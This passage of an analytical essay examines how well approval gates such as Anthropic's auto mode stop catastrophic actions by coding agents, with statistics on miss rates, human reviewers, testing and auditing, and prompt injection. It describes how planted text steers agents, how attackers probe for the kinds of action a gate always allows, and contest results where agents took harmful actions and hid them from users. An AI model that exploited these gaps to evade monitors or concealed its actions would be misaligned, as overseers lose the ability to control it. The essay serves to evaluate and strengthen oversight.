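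This failure occurs because the classifier can't read tool outputs, including the listing that shows who owns which job. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. The classifier can still detect that a command affects many things at once, and it missed somewhat fewer of the broad commands than of the single-target ones, though part of that difference came from the mix of tasks.

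A miss rate is an average over the dangerous actions in a particular test, and the tests by Anthropic and by Ji, Li and colleagues used very different actions. Anthropic used actions that went noticeably too far in ordinary work. The actions in Ji, Li and colleagues' ambiguous tasks differed from permitted ones only in details that the classifier couldn't see, and about a third of them never reached the classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

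A company's own miss rate depends on the mix of catastrophic actions its agents attempt. If a tenth of those attempts resembled the ambiguous tasks, with a miss rate of 70%, and the rest resembled Anthropic's overeager actions, the gate would miss about 22%. With an even split, it would miss about 44%.

Honest mistakes probably belong nearer the ambiguous end, because the command is ordinary and only its target is wrong. The PocketOS deletion has features of both ends. A classifier that couldn't see tool outputs could not have detected that the volume held live data. But Anthropic says auto mode blocks searching through files for spare credentials, so it might have stopped that agent one step earlier.

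### When the command doesn't show the harm

The same command can be safe in one project and dangerous in another. In Wu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent runs "make clean && make". Depending on the project's Makefile, this may delete only the build folder, or it may delete the source code and its whole history.

For each of the 102 tasks with a destructive tool, Wu and colleagues made a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. A gate that reads only the request and the command must treat both twins alike, so if it misses 10% of the dangerous twins, it must block 90% of the safe ones. Changing its threshold reduces one error rate only by increasing the other.

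Auto mode let most of the dangerous tasks and their safe twins through. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The approver needed information about what the command would do, which Wu and colleagues supplied by running it in a sandbox first.

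On the SABER tasks, auto mode reduced the harm rate by about a quarter, from 19.7% to 14.8%. Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so their results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic ships. The baseline also ran in different agent software, so the comparison is approximate.

An agent judging its own actions has one advantage here over auto mode's classifier, which would never see the Makefile's contents. The agent can read the file before running the command, though it may not do so.

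### How people compare

Anthropic's figure for the share of permission prompts users approve rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts. Two other Anthropic figures make it more likely that they have. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

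Anthropic then directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like a coding study, run in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and auto mode judged the same commands.

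| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

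The table also shows that the testers would have added little to auto mode. They stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the company had asked a person about every command that auto mode allowed, the combined miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%, and all the prompts would have come back.

What happens after the gate stops an action matters even more. Auto mode refuses the action and tells the agent to find another way. If it had asked the testers instead, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of the 937 commands it caught, and the combined miss rate would have been 87%. The way testers treated plans suggests that people might well pay more attention to a rare prompt that carries a warning than to the fiftieth routine one. But a company should test this before relying on it, particularly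 if it wants a gate that hands every high-stakes action to a person.

The testers in this study had no code or data of their own at risk, and a developer who saw a command aimed at their own production database might react faster. The dangerous commands were also conspicuous and unrelated to any mistakes the agent had made during the task, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Its data from real sessions are consistent with the study's results, since manual approval was associated with more unrequested production-level harm than auto mode was.

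On this evidence, auto mode seems safer than the average user who clicks through prompts. Yet the same announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. These positions are compatible because auto mode can be safer than careless approval but less safe than careful review, and the same person may do either at different times.

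The study did not test careful reviewers. To beat auto mode on these commands, a person would have to stop more than 89% of them, over six times as many as the testers did. Someone who reviews a few production changes a day and expects each one to matter may be able to do that, but it is much less likely for someone who has answered 50 prompts in an afternoon. So the advice makes most sense if the company sends only production changes to a reviewer.

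Many users won't make that separation because they keep the default mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the default is now auto mode for interactive sessions on every plan. This is a clear improvement for people who used to bypass permission checks, but it could be worse for the few who reviewed production commands carefully, unless they change the setting.

### The measured rates beside the ceiling

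The next table compares the miss rates with the company's 0.4% ceiling. The last column shows how many undetected catastrophes a year the company would suffer if each miss rate held for its 25 attempts.

| Gate and test | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate | Multiple of the ceiling | Undetected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, synthetic leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 14 | 1.4 |
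| Auto mode, commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | 28 | 2.8 |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 43 | 4.3 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier read | 91 | 70% | 176 | 18 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks, including file edits | 142 | 81% | 203 | 20 |
| Human testers, planted commands | 1,053 | 86% | 216 | 22 |

Every gate in the table has a rate more than ten times the ceiling. If catastrophic attempts were ten times rarer than assumed, the ceiling would rise to 4%, still below the lowest rate in the table. The table has no row for self-assessment because none of these studies measured it as a gate. On YoloFS, the agent left a third of the damage in place. Taken as a rate for self-assessment, that would be more than 80 times the ceiling, but it comes from one model on one kind of task.

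OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer much like auto mode, and Anthropic's announcement gives a figure of 5.83% for it. This is the share of planted-instruction attacks that succeeded. It doesn't belong in the table because it depends on how often the agent fell for an attack as well as how often the reviewer stopped the result. By default, the Codex reviewer checks only requests that leave the workspace, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a command that destroyed files inside the workspace would usually never reach it.

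None of these tests was limited to catastrophic actions. The overeager actions range from a misplaced credential to a migration on a production database, and many of the unsafe actions in the ambiguous tasks would have deleted a single job or file. Catastrophic actions may be easier for a gate to recognise, because deleting a production database looks worse than deleting a branch.

Ji, Li and colleagues' results offer limited support for this. When they moved the same tasks from a low-impact setting to a high-impact one, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. It flagged more safe and unsafe actions alike, and was no better at telling them apart.

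## Testing whether a very low miss rate is real

Every published miss rate for a gate is far above the 500-developer company's 0.4% ceiling, and a few dozen cases were enough to establish that. Showing that a better gate meets the ceiling would take many more cases, and most of the difficulty is finding realistic ones.

### What 52 cases can support

Anthropic's 17% corresponds to nine misses among 52 overeager actions. If those 52 were a random draw from all the overeager actions auto mode faces, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would run from roughly 9% to 30%. At 25 attempts a year, that would mean two to seven undetected catastrophes annually. The interval is wide, but the result is more than enough to reject the gate, because a gate with a true miss rate of 0.4% would miss nine or more of 52 actions less than once in a billion tests.

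The same 52 cases were too few to justify approving a gate. Even if auto mode had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been almost 6%, or 14 times the ceiling.

The 6.6% miss rate of auto mode's first stage doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52 actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same actions, though it doesn't say so. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the classifier's answers but adds no new actions, so the interval would stay nearly as wide.

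Both figures are probably also somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic used this test set to decide how cautious the first stage should be and to compare versions of the classifier that read different parts of the transcript. A gate tends to do better on the cases its developers used to adjust it than on new ones.

### The rule of three

If a gate has a miss rate of *m* and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still plausible after *n* catches and no misses, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *m* the chance is almost exactly e^(−*mn*), which equals 0.05 when *mn* is 3.0. This gives the **rule of three**: after *n* attempts without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 3/*n*. (The two-sided intervals used earlier for the base rate have 3.69 in place of the 3.)

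In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

To show a miss rate below 0.4%, the company needs 750 catastrophic attempts (3 / 0.004) without a miss. At 25 attempts a year, that takes 30 years. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, or 120 years.

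A busier company would not collect enough attempts any sooner, because more traffic brings more attempts but lowers the ceiling on the miss rate by the same factor. The ceiling is *T* / (*N* × *p*), so the test needs 3 × *N* × *p* / *T* attempts. At *N* × *p* attempts a year, collecting them takes 3 / *T* years, which is 30 years if the tolerance is one undetected catastrophe in ten years.

Pooling records across companies helps, as long as each company accepts its own risk. A provider serving 1,000 companies of this size would see 750 attempts in about eight working days, and could use them to test the 0.4% ceiling if it could recognise the misses.

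Even a good gate will often fail a test that allows no misses. The table shows how many attempts the company needs if it allows one or two misses, and how often gates with true miss rates of 0.2% and 0.1% would pass.

| Misses allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 0.4% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 22% | 47% |
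| 1 | 1,190 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 1,575 | 39% | 79% |

The company has to choose the row before it starts testing. If it adds cases after each miss until the record looks good enough, it will approve too many bad gates.

A clean record of 750 attempts also gives only limited assurance about future attempts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). If we count attempts instead of hours, the chance of no misses in the next ten years' 250 attempts is 750 / 1,000, or 75%. Raising it to 95% would take 4,750 clean attempts.

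The upper limit shouldn't be used as the best estimate, either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper limits can backfire when people carry them into later decisions, and recommends using everything known beforehand. If no miss rate is favored in advance, the average estimate after 750 clean attempts is about 0.13%, a third of the limit, and that is the figure to use when comparing expected losses. But published gates have miss rates between about 6% and 81%, which is a reason to start out pessimistic about a new one.

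### Auditing what the gate allowed

False alarms are easy to find in ordinary logs because each one stops an action and forces a retry or bothers a developer, but a miss looks like any other permitted command. At a 17% miss rate, the company's logs would contain about four misses a year among nearly 25 million permitted actions, and someone would identify one only if they discovered the harm and traced it back to the command.

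Reviewers can look for misses by reading a random sample of permitted actions. This works well for common, minor damage. At the rate in Tang and colleagues' logs, a sample of 10,000 would contain around a dozen cases of easily reversed damage if the gate stopped few of them. Catastrophes are too rare to find this way. With one miss per six million permitted actions, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none, and by the rule of three that result would be compatible with up to 7,500 misses a year. To show that there are no more than 0.1 a year, reviewers would have to read 750 million actions, or 30 years of the company's traffic, and find no misses.

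Reviewers can estimate the miss rate better by concentrating on suspicious actions. A scoring program ranks every permitted action, preferably using evidence the gate didn't have, such as tool outputs and what the command changed. Reviewers then read a larger share of the high-scoring actions. A miss that had probability *q* of being read counts as 1/*q* misses in the estimate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to measure how often language models get easy maths problems wrong. The errors were heavily concentrated in particular input values. In one problem about juggling, about 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Sampling such values more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The estimate is unbiased only if every input that could cause a failure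 has some chance of being selected, so the method also draws some samples from the ordinary distribution.

In auto mode, the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears form a ready-made suspicious group. By Anthropic's figures, they make up about 8% of traffic but about 60% of the missed overeager actions. The group still contains two million actions a year at the company, so reviewers would need to rank the actions within it further.

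Suppose the company audits a year's permitted actions in three groups and reviews 5,000 from each. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Permitted actions | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Each miss counts as | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Somewhat suspicious | 495,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 300 |
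| All others | 24.4 million | 5,000 | 0 | 4,880 | 0 | 14,600 |

The 15,000 reviews take 2,500 hours at ten minutes each and cost $300,000 at $120 an hour. If the gate had three confirmed misses that year and stopped 22 catastrophic attempts, its estimated miss rate is 3 in 25, or 12%. Three misses in one year are enough to reject a gate that should allow only one every ten years.

If reviewers had instead found no misses in any group, the company still couldn't have approved the gate, because the last group alone could contain up to 14,600 misses. It's implausible that so many catastrophes went unnoticed, but the audit couldn't rule out five, either. Finding a single miss in that group would have added 4,880 to the estimate. This kind of audit can expose a bad gate with little reviewing, but it can certify a good one only if the company has an independent reason to trust the suspicion scores.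 If the scoring program overlooks the same dangers as the gate, the worst misses will be in the group that reviewers check least.

There is some evidence that selective auditing misses many more unsafe records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a language model that audits records of agents' work. The auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe records, but only 37% when an untuned trigger decided when to run it. It wrongly flagged 12% to 13% of safe records in both arrangements, so people would have to check the records it flagged.

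### Stand-ins for real catastrophes

Since real attempts are too rare, a company has to test its gate mostly on substitutes.

A planted case is a staged catastrophic action that the company inserts into ordinary traffic. Either the action targets a decoy or a switch keeps the command from running. Planted cases test the whole path an action takes, including exemptions and outages that a test of the classifier alone would skip. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers were planted cases. Because planted cases don't arise from a misunderstanding by the agent, they are probably easier to catch than real attempts.

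Synthetic cases are even easier to produce, because a language model can write thousands of them. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic leaks give an interval for the miss rate of about 4.4% to 7.3%, far narrower than the one from its 52 real actions. But the narrower interval applies only to the kind of leaks the generator produced. A model asked to write dangerous actions will probably write ones that models classify as dangerous.

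Replaying past incidents tests a gate on real misunderstandings. A company could rebuild the PocketOS session up to the deletion request and see whether its gate stops the request. But there are few well-documented incidents, and developers who have read about them may already have adjusted their gates to catch them. Replays also leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

Another way to collect test cases is to let an agent make its own mistakes. Engineers stage hazards in a sandbox, run the company's agent on ordinary-looking tasks, and keep every catastrophic action it proposes as a test for the gate. If the agent proposes such an action in one run in five, collecting 750 cases takes about 3,750 runs. This is probably the best source of honest mistakes, because the gate has to judge commands that an agent had reason to think were safe. The method still covers only hazards the engineers thought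 of.

#### The mix of cases

Suppose the gate passes 750 tests without a miss, but 675 of them are blatant, such as a command to delete every production database, and 75 look like routine maintenance. For those 75, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/75, or 4%, on the miss rate. If half of the company's real attempts look like routine maintenance, the gate could still miss 2% of all attempts, which is five times the 0.4% ceiling.

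The company could test more of the hard cases and then weight the miss rate for each kind of case by how common that kind is in practice. It can make as many test cases of each kind as it likes, but the weights have to come from real attempts. It has 25 of those a year and recognises only some of them.

#### Repeated trials

Running one scenario many times makes a test look larger than it is. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, that reported a 0.00% success rate for prompt injection against auto mode across 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the evaluation had only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%.

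The effective number of independent cases usually lies between the number of scenarios and the total number of runs. If the results of any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then *s* scenarios run *k* times each are equivalent to about *sk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent cases. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 2.3%.

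Testing variations of the same few tasks has the same effect. The 81% miss rate that Ji, Li and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks would have an interval of about 74% to 87% if the unsafe actions were independent. But according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the 128 prompts are variations on four jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored build files. The rate for a fifth job could easily lie outside that interval.

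#### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in labelling which test actions are catastrophic limit how low a miss rate anyone can measure. If 5% of the actions labelled catastrophic were really acceptable, a perfect gate would allow them and score a 5% miss rate. To measure a rate near 0.4%, the company can have at most a couple of wrong labels in 750. In Ji, Li and colleagues' study, the model that labelled the actions disagreed with a human checker on six of 50, or 12%.

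Label errors can also distort comparisons. *The Agent Knew* (2026) used a model to judge whether agents' reports of their own conduct were candid. In a blind check of 235 items, 42% to 71% of the "candid" labels were wrong in the control conditions, but only 10% to 11% were wrong where the researchers had intervened to change the agents' behaviour. Correcting for these errors made the study's effects larger, but in another study it could just as easily make them smaller. A company that uses one model's labels to compare two gates runs the same risk.

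People can recheck every apparent miss, since a good gate produces only a handful. They should see those cases mixed with some that the gate caught, without knowing which are which, because a reviewer who knows that the gate allowed an action may look for reasons to call it harmless.

### The older limits on testing

Engineers worked through much of this problem when computers began controlling aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a test running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

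Fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed one bug after another. For one program, the trend reached the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

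The company's target of at most one undetected catastrophe in ten years is about 10⁻⁵ an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability, not the "ultrareliability" they consider impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The company's ceiling on the miss rate is 40 times higher than that. A provider that tolerates only one catastrophe in ten years across all 1,000 customers needs a miss rate 25 times lower than the guidelines' limit.

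A gate also has an advantage over a flight-control computer because, as Butler and Finelli note, a system that rarely receives an input can be tested much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their standard takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. The company's gate receives a catastrophic attempt about every two weeks and can judge one in seconds, so 750 test cases might take an hour to run. Butler and Finelli add that testers must work out whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the test. For a gate, that means building realistic cases and labelling them correctly.

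Littlewood and Strigini also said that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. I think this part of their 1993 argument applies most directly to gates. A company can run 750 tests in an afternoon, but it may need years to learn whether the tests resemble its agents' real mistakes.

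Combining two gates doesn't reduce the number of test cases needed. If each gate misses 6% of attempts and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.36%, which is just under the ceiling. Showing that one gate misses less than 6% takes only 50 cases with no misses. But checking that the errors are independent requires counting how often both gates miss the same attempt, which again takes about 750 cases. Butler and Finelli make this argument about backup programs written by separate teams. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

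### Extrapolating from smaller samples

A yes-or-no test result doesn't show how likely the gate was to fail. A gate that blocked two actions in a test might allow one of them once in a thousand tries and the other once in three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to predict failures that a test was too small to show.

They define a query's **elicitation probability** as the chance that a model shows a given behaviour in response to it. In most experiments they calculated this from the probabilities the model assigns to particular outputs, and in one they estimated it by sampling each query at least 100 times. The risk in a large deployment comes mainly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to predict how high those probabilities will get.

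To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score at the high end. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

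Suppose one query in 100 has a probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The values of −ln *p* are 6.9 and 4.6, so increasing the number of queries tenfold multiplies −ln *p* by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, we can use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast that −ln *p* will be 3.07 for the top query in 10,000 and 2.05 for the top query in 100,000, which gives probabilities of about 4.6% and 13%.

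Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different background instructions. These forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need the forecast.

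To apply the method to a gate, a company would treat each catastrophic attempt as a query and the gate allowing it as the behaviour. It could estimate the probability that the gate allows each test case by running the gate on it many times, or read the probability the classifier assigns to "allow" if its provider exposes that. The miss rate is the average of these probabilities across the test cases. A hundred test cases that the gate blocked could then give an estimate such as 0.1%, whereas the rule of three would give only an upper limit of 3%.

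The estimate would be badly wrong if the gate has a separate group of hard cases. Suppose one attempt in 250 rests on a false belief that the gate shares, and the gate always allows these attempts. They alone produce a 0.4% miss rate, but a sample of 100 attempts has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary cases, and a line fitted through them would not predict the missing group. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

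They also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they exclude adversaries who adapt. Their forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The shared distribution is a large assumption for a company whose main uncertainty is whether its test cases resemble real attempts.

Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed to measure each probability. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results. These methods could find a one-in-a-million failure on a given prompt, but they don't supply realistic prompts.

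### When an update voids the evidence

A measured miss rate applies only to the version of the gate and the mix of attempts that were tested, so it no longer holds if the gate's model, instructions or inputs change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make a program. To be as confident as before, the operator has to run the changed program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

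If the agent changes and the gate doesn't, the gate's miss rate on each kind of case still holds, but the mix of cases may change. Suppose a gate misses 0.1% of blatant attempts and 4% of those that look routine. If 5% of attempts look routine, the gate misses about 0.3% overall and meets the ceiling. If a new agent makes fewer crude mistakes, so that 20% of attempts look routine, the same gate misses about 0.9%.

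A company that changes models every six months sees 12 or 13 real attempts per version, so nearly all its evidence about each version has to come from stored test cases. It can rerun them in about an hour after every update, provided that it keeps the gate's model on a fixed version and the supplier doesn't replace that version without notice.

Each time developers adjust the gate after seeing which stored cases it missed, the set becomes a worse guide to how the gate will handle new ones. A rerun with no misses then shows that old failures haven't returned, but it doesn't establish a 0.4% miss rate. To establish that rate, the company needs a reserve of at least 750 cases that the gate's developers have never seen, and it has to replace any that they do see.

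## Allowing for manipulation of what the gate reads

The calculations so far assume that every catastrophic attempt is an accident. They don't apply to prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text for the agent to read decides how many attempts there are and what they look like.

The number of accidents grows with use, but the number of attacks depends on how many people want something the company has and how easily they can try to get it. A weak gate can also lead to more attacks, though not more accidents, because someone who finds a way past it has every reason to use it again.

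Manipulation also changes the miss rate. Suppose there are 250 kinds of catastrophic action, and the gate stops 249 of them but always allows the last. If accidents are spread evenly over the kinds, the gate misses 0.4% of them, which is exactly the company's ceiling. An attacker who knows which kind gets through will use only that kind, and the gate will miss every attack. An attacker who doesn't know, but tries the kinds in random order, will find it after about 125 tries on average.

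Those attempts may never appear in the company's logs, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial coding agent, test attacks on it at home and send the company only the version that worked. Only the supplier might notice the testing, since it runs on the supplier's servers.

### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *a* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

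1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If *a* is 1%, the chance that at least one try succeeds is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Auto mode's limit of twenty blocks in a session would keep the chance within one session to about 18%, but an attacker who can send another email may get another session.

Real tries are not independent, and published results for repeated tries are lower than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with measurements on two benchmarks from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to attack AI models. The Opus 4.5 measurements are from the older benchmark and appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other measurements are from the newer benchmark and appear in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

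| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The gap arises because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In an extreme case, an attack always works in one situation in 100 and never in the other 99. A single try in a randomly chosen situation then has a 1% chance of success. Making 100 tries in that same situation still gives only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, because 99 times out of 100 the attacker is repeating something that can't work.

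The same system card shows this clustering in coding tasks. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of them succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, each with that chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in 13.

Clustering protects a company less than these figures suggest. An attacker who abandons a resistant target for another regains much of the success the formula predicts. Attackers also learn from failure, which raises *a*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 contestants on 13 models. Successes against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of ideas. Against a few models, the rate of success increased partway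 through, possibly because someone had found a strategy others could reuse.

### Why self-assessment is especially exposed

An agent that judges its own actions has already read the attacker's text. Suppose an attacker plants a note in a project's documentation saying that a database is an expired copy awaiting removal. An agent trying to free disk space decides to delete the database and, if asked about the stakes, rates the deletion as minor. As with an honest mistake, the same false belief leads to both the deletion and the low rating, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat the rating separately.

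If planted text steers the agent in 2% of tries and a separate gate independently misses 10% of the resulting actions, 0.2% of tries succeed. If the gate is instead the agent's own judgment, and the text fools that judgment whenever it fools the agent, the full 2% succeed.

The true figure probably lies between the two. A planted command can make an agent act without convincing it that the action is safe, so an agent forced to rate every step might still rate that action as dangerous. False information is harder to catch this way than a bare command.

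Dziemian and colleagues' contest gives some indirect evidence. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply gave no sign in about 24% of the cases where it took the action. Planted text that controls what an agent does therefore often controls what it reports. But a reply to a user isn't a rating of stakes, and the contestants were trying to get agents to conceal their actions because the rules rewarded it.

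The contest's overall success rates run from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate the harm because they exclude attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it afterwards, which doesn't help a company whose data has already leaked. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

A second call to the same model that includes only the proposed action would leave out the planted text, but also any genuine evidence the agent had collected. The same tradeoff applies to a separate classifier.

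### What a separate classifier should read

| What the judge reads | How planted text can reach it | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's whole conversation | Directly, and through the agent's own prose | Little, but the text it relies on may be false |
| The user's messages and the tool calls (auto mode) | Only through the tool calls the agent writes | Where a target or other detail came from |
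| The proposed action alone | Only through that action | Where details came from, and what the user asked for |

Material that an agent fetches is a more dangerous source of manipulation than the user's messages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier public contest with about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. Attacks planted in third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct messages.

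Auto mode's classifier never sees that material. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send a project's secrets to an outside address "for validation". The classifier doesn't need to read the file, because sending secrets to a stranger goes against what the user asked for, whatever prompted it. The classifier also doesn't see the agent's prose, so a deceived agent can't pass the attacker's argument on to it.

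The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where details came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, and someone has emailed the agent a false account number for one supplier. The classifier reads the user's request and a payment to an account, which don't show whether the number came from the company's supplier records or from the email. Blocking every account number that the user didn't type would stop almost all the payments, but allowing them would let the email's writer choose the account. The classifier can miss an agent's honest mistakes for the same reason, such as cancelling the wrong job, but an attacker will exploit this weakness deliberately.

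A partial remedy is to give the classifier facts ordinary software has looked up, instead of text the agent has read. Auto mode now does this when it checks whether a code repository is public or private. Planting a sentence in a file doesn't change the hosting service's record. The company could likewise have software check each account number against its supplier list and pass on only the result.

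Delegation can also distort what the classifier reads. When a main agent hands a task to a subagent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the subagent's classifier would treat anything the main agent asked for as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, but then it only attaches a warning.

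Auto mode also has a probe, which scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. An attack must then get past the probe, steer the agent and get the resulting action past a classifier that never reads the attacker's text. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than getting past either layer alone. That seems right, but multiplying the two layers' miss rates would be justified only if their misses were independent.

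### The tests published in August 2026

The outside evaluation that ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each came from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned to attack both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. A success would have meant serious harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic published these success rates:

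| | Permission checks off | Automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

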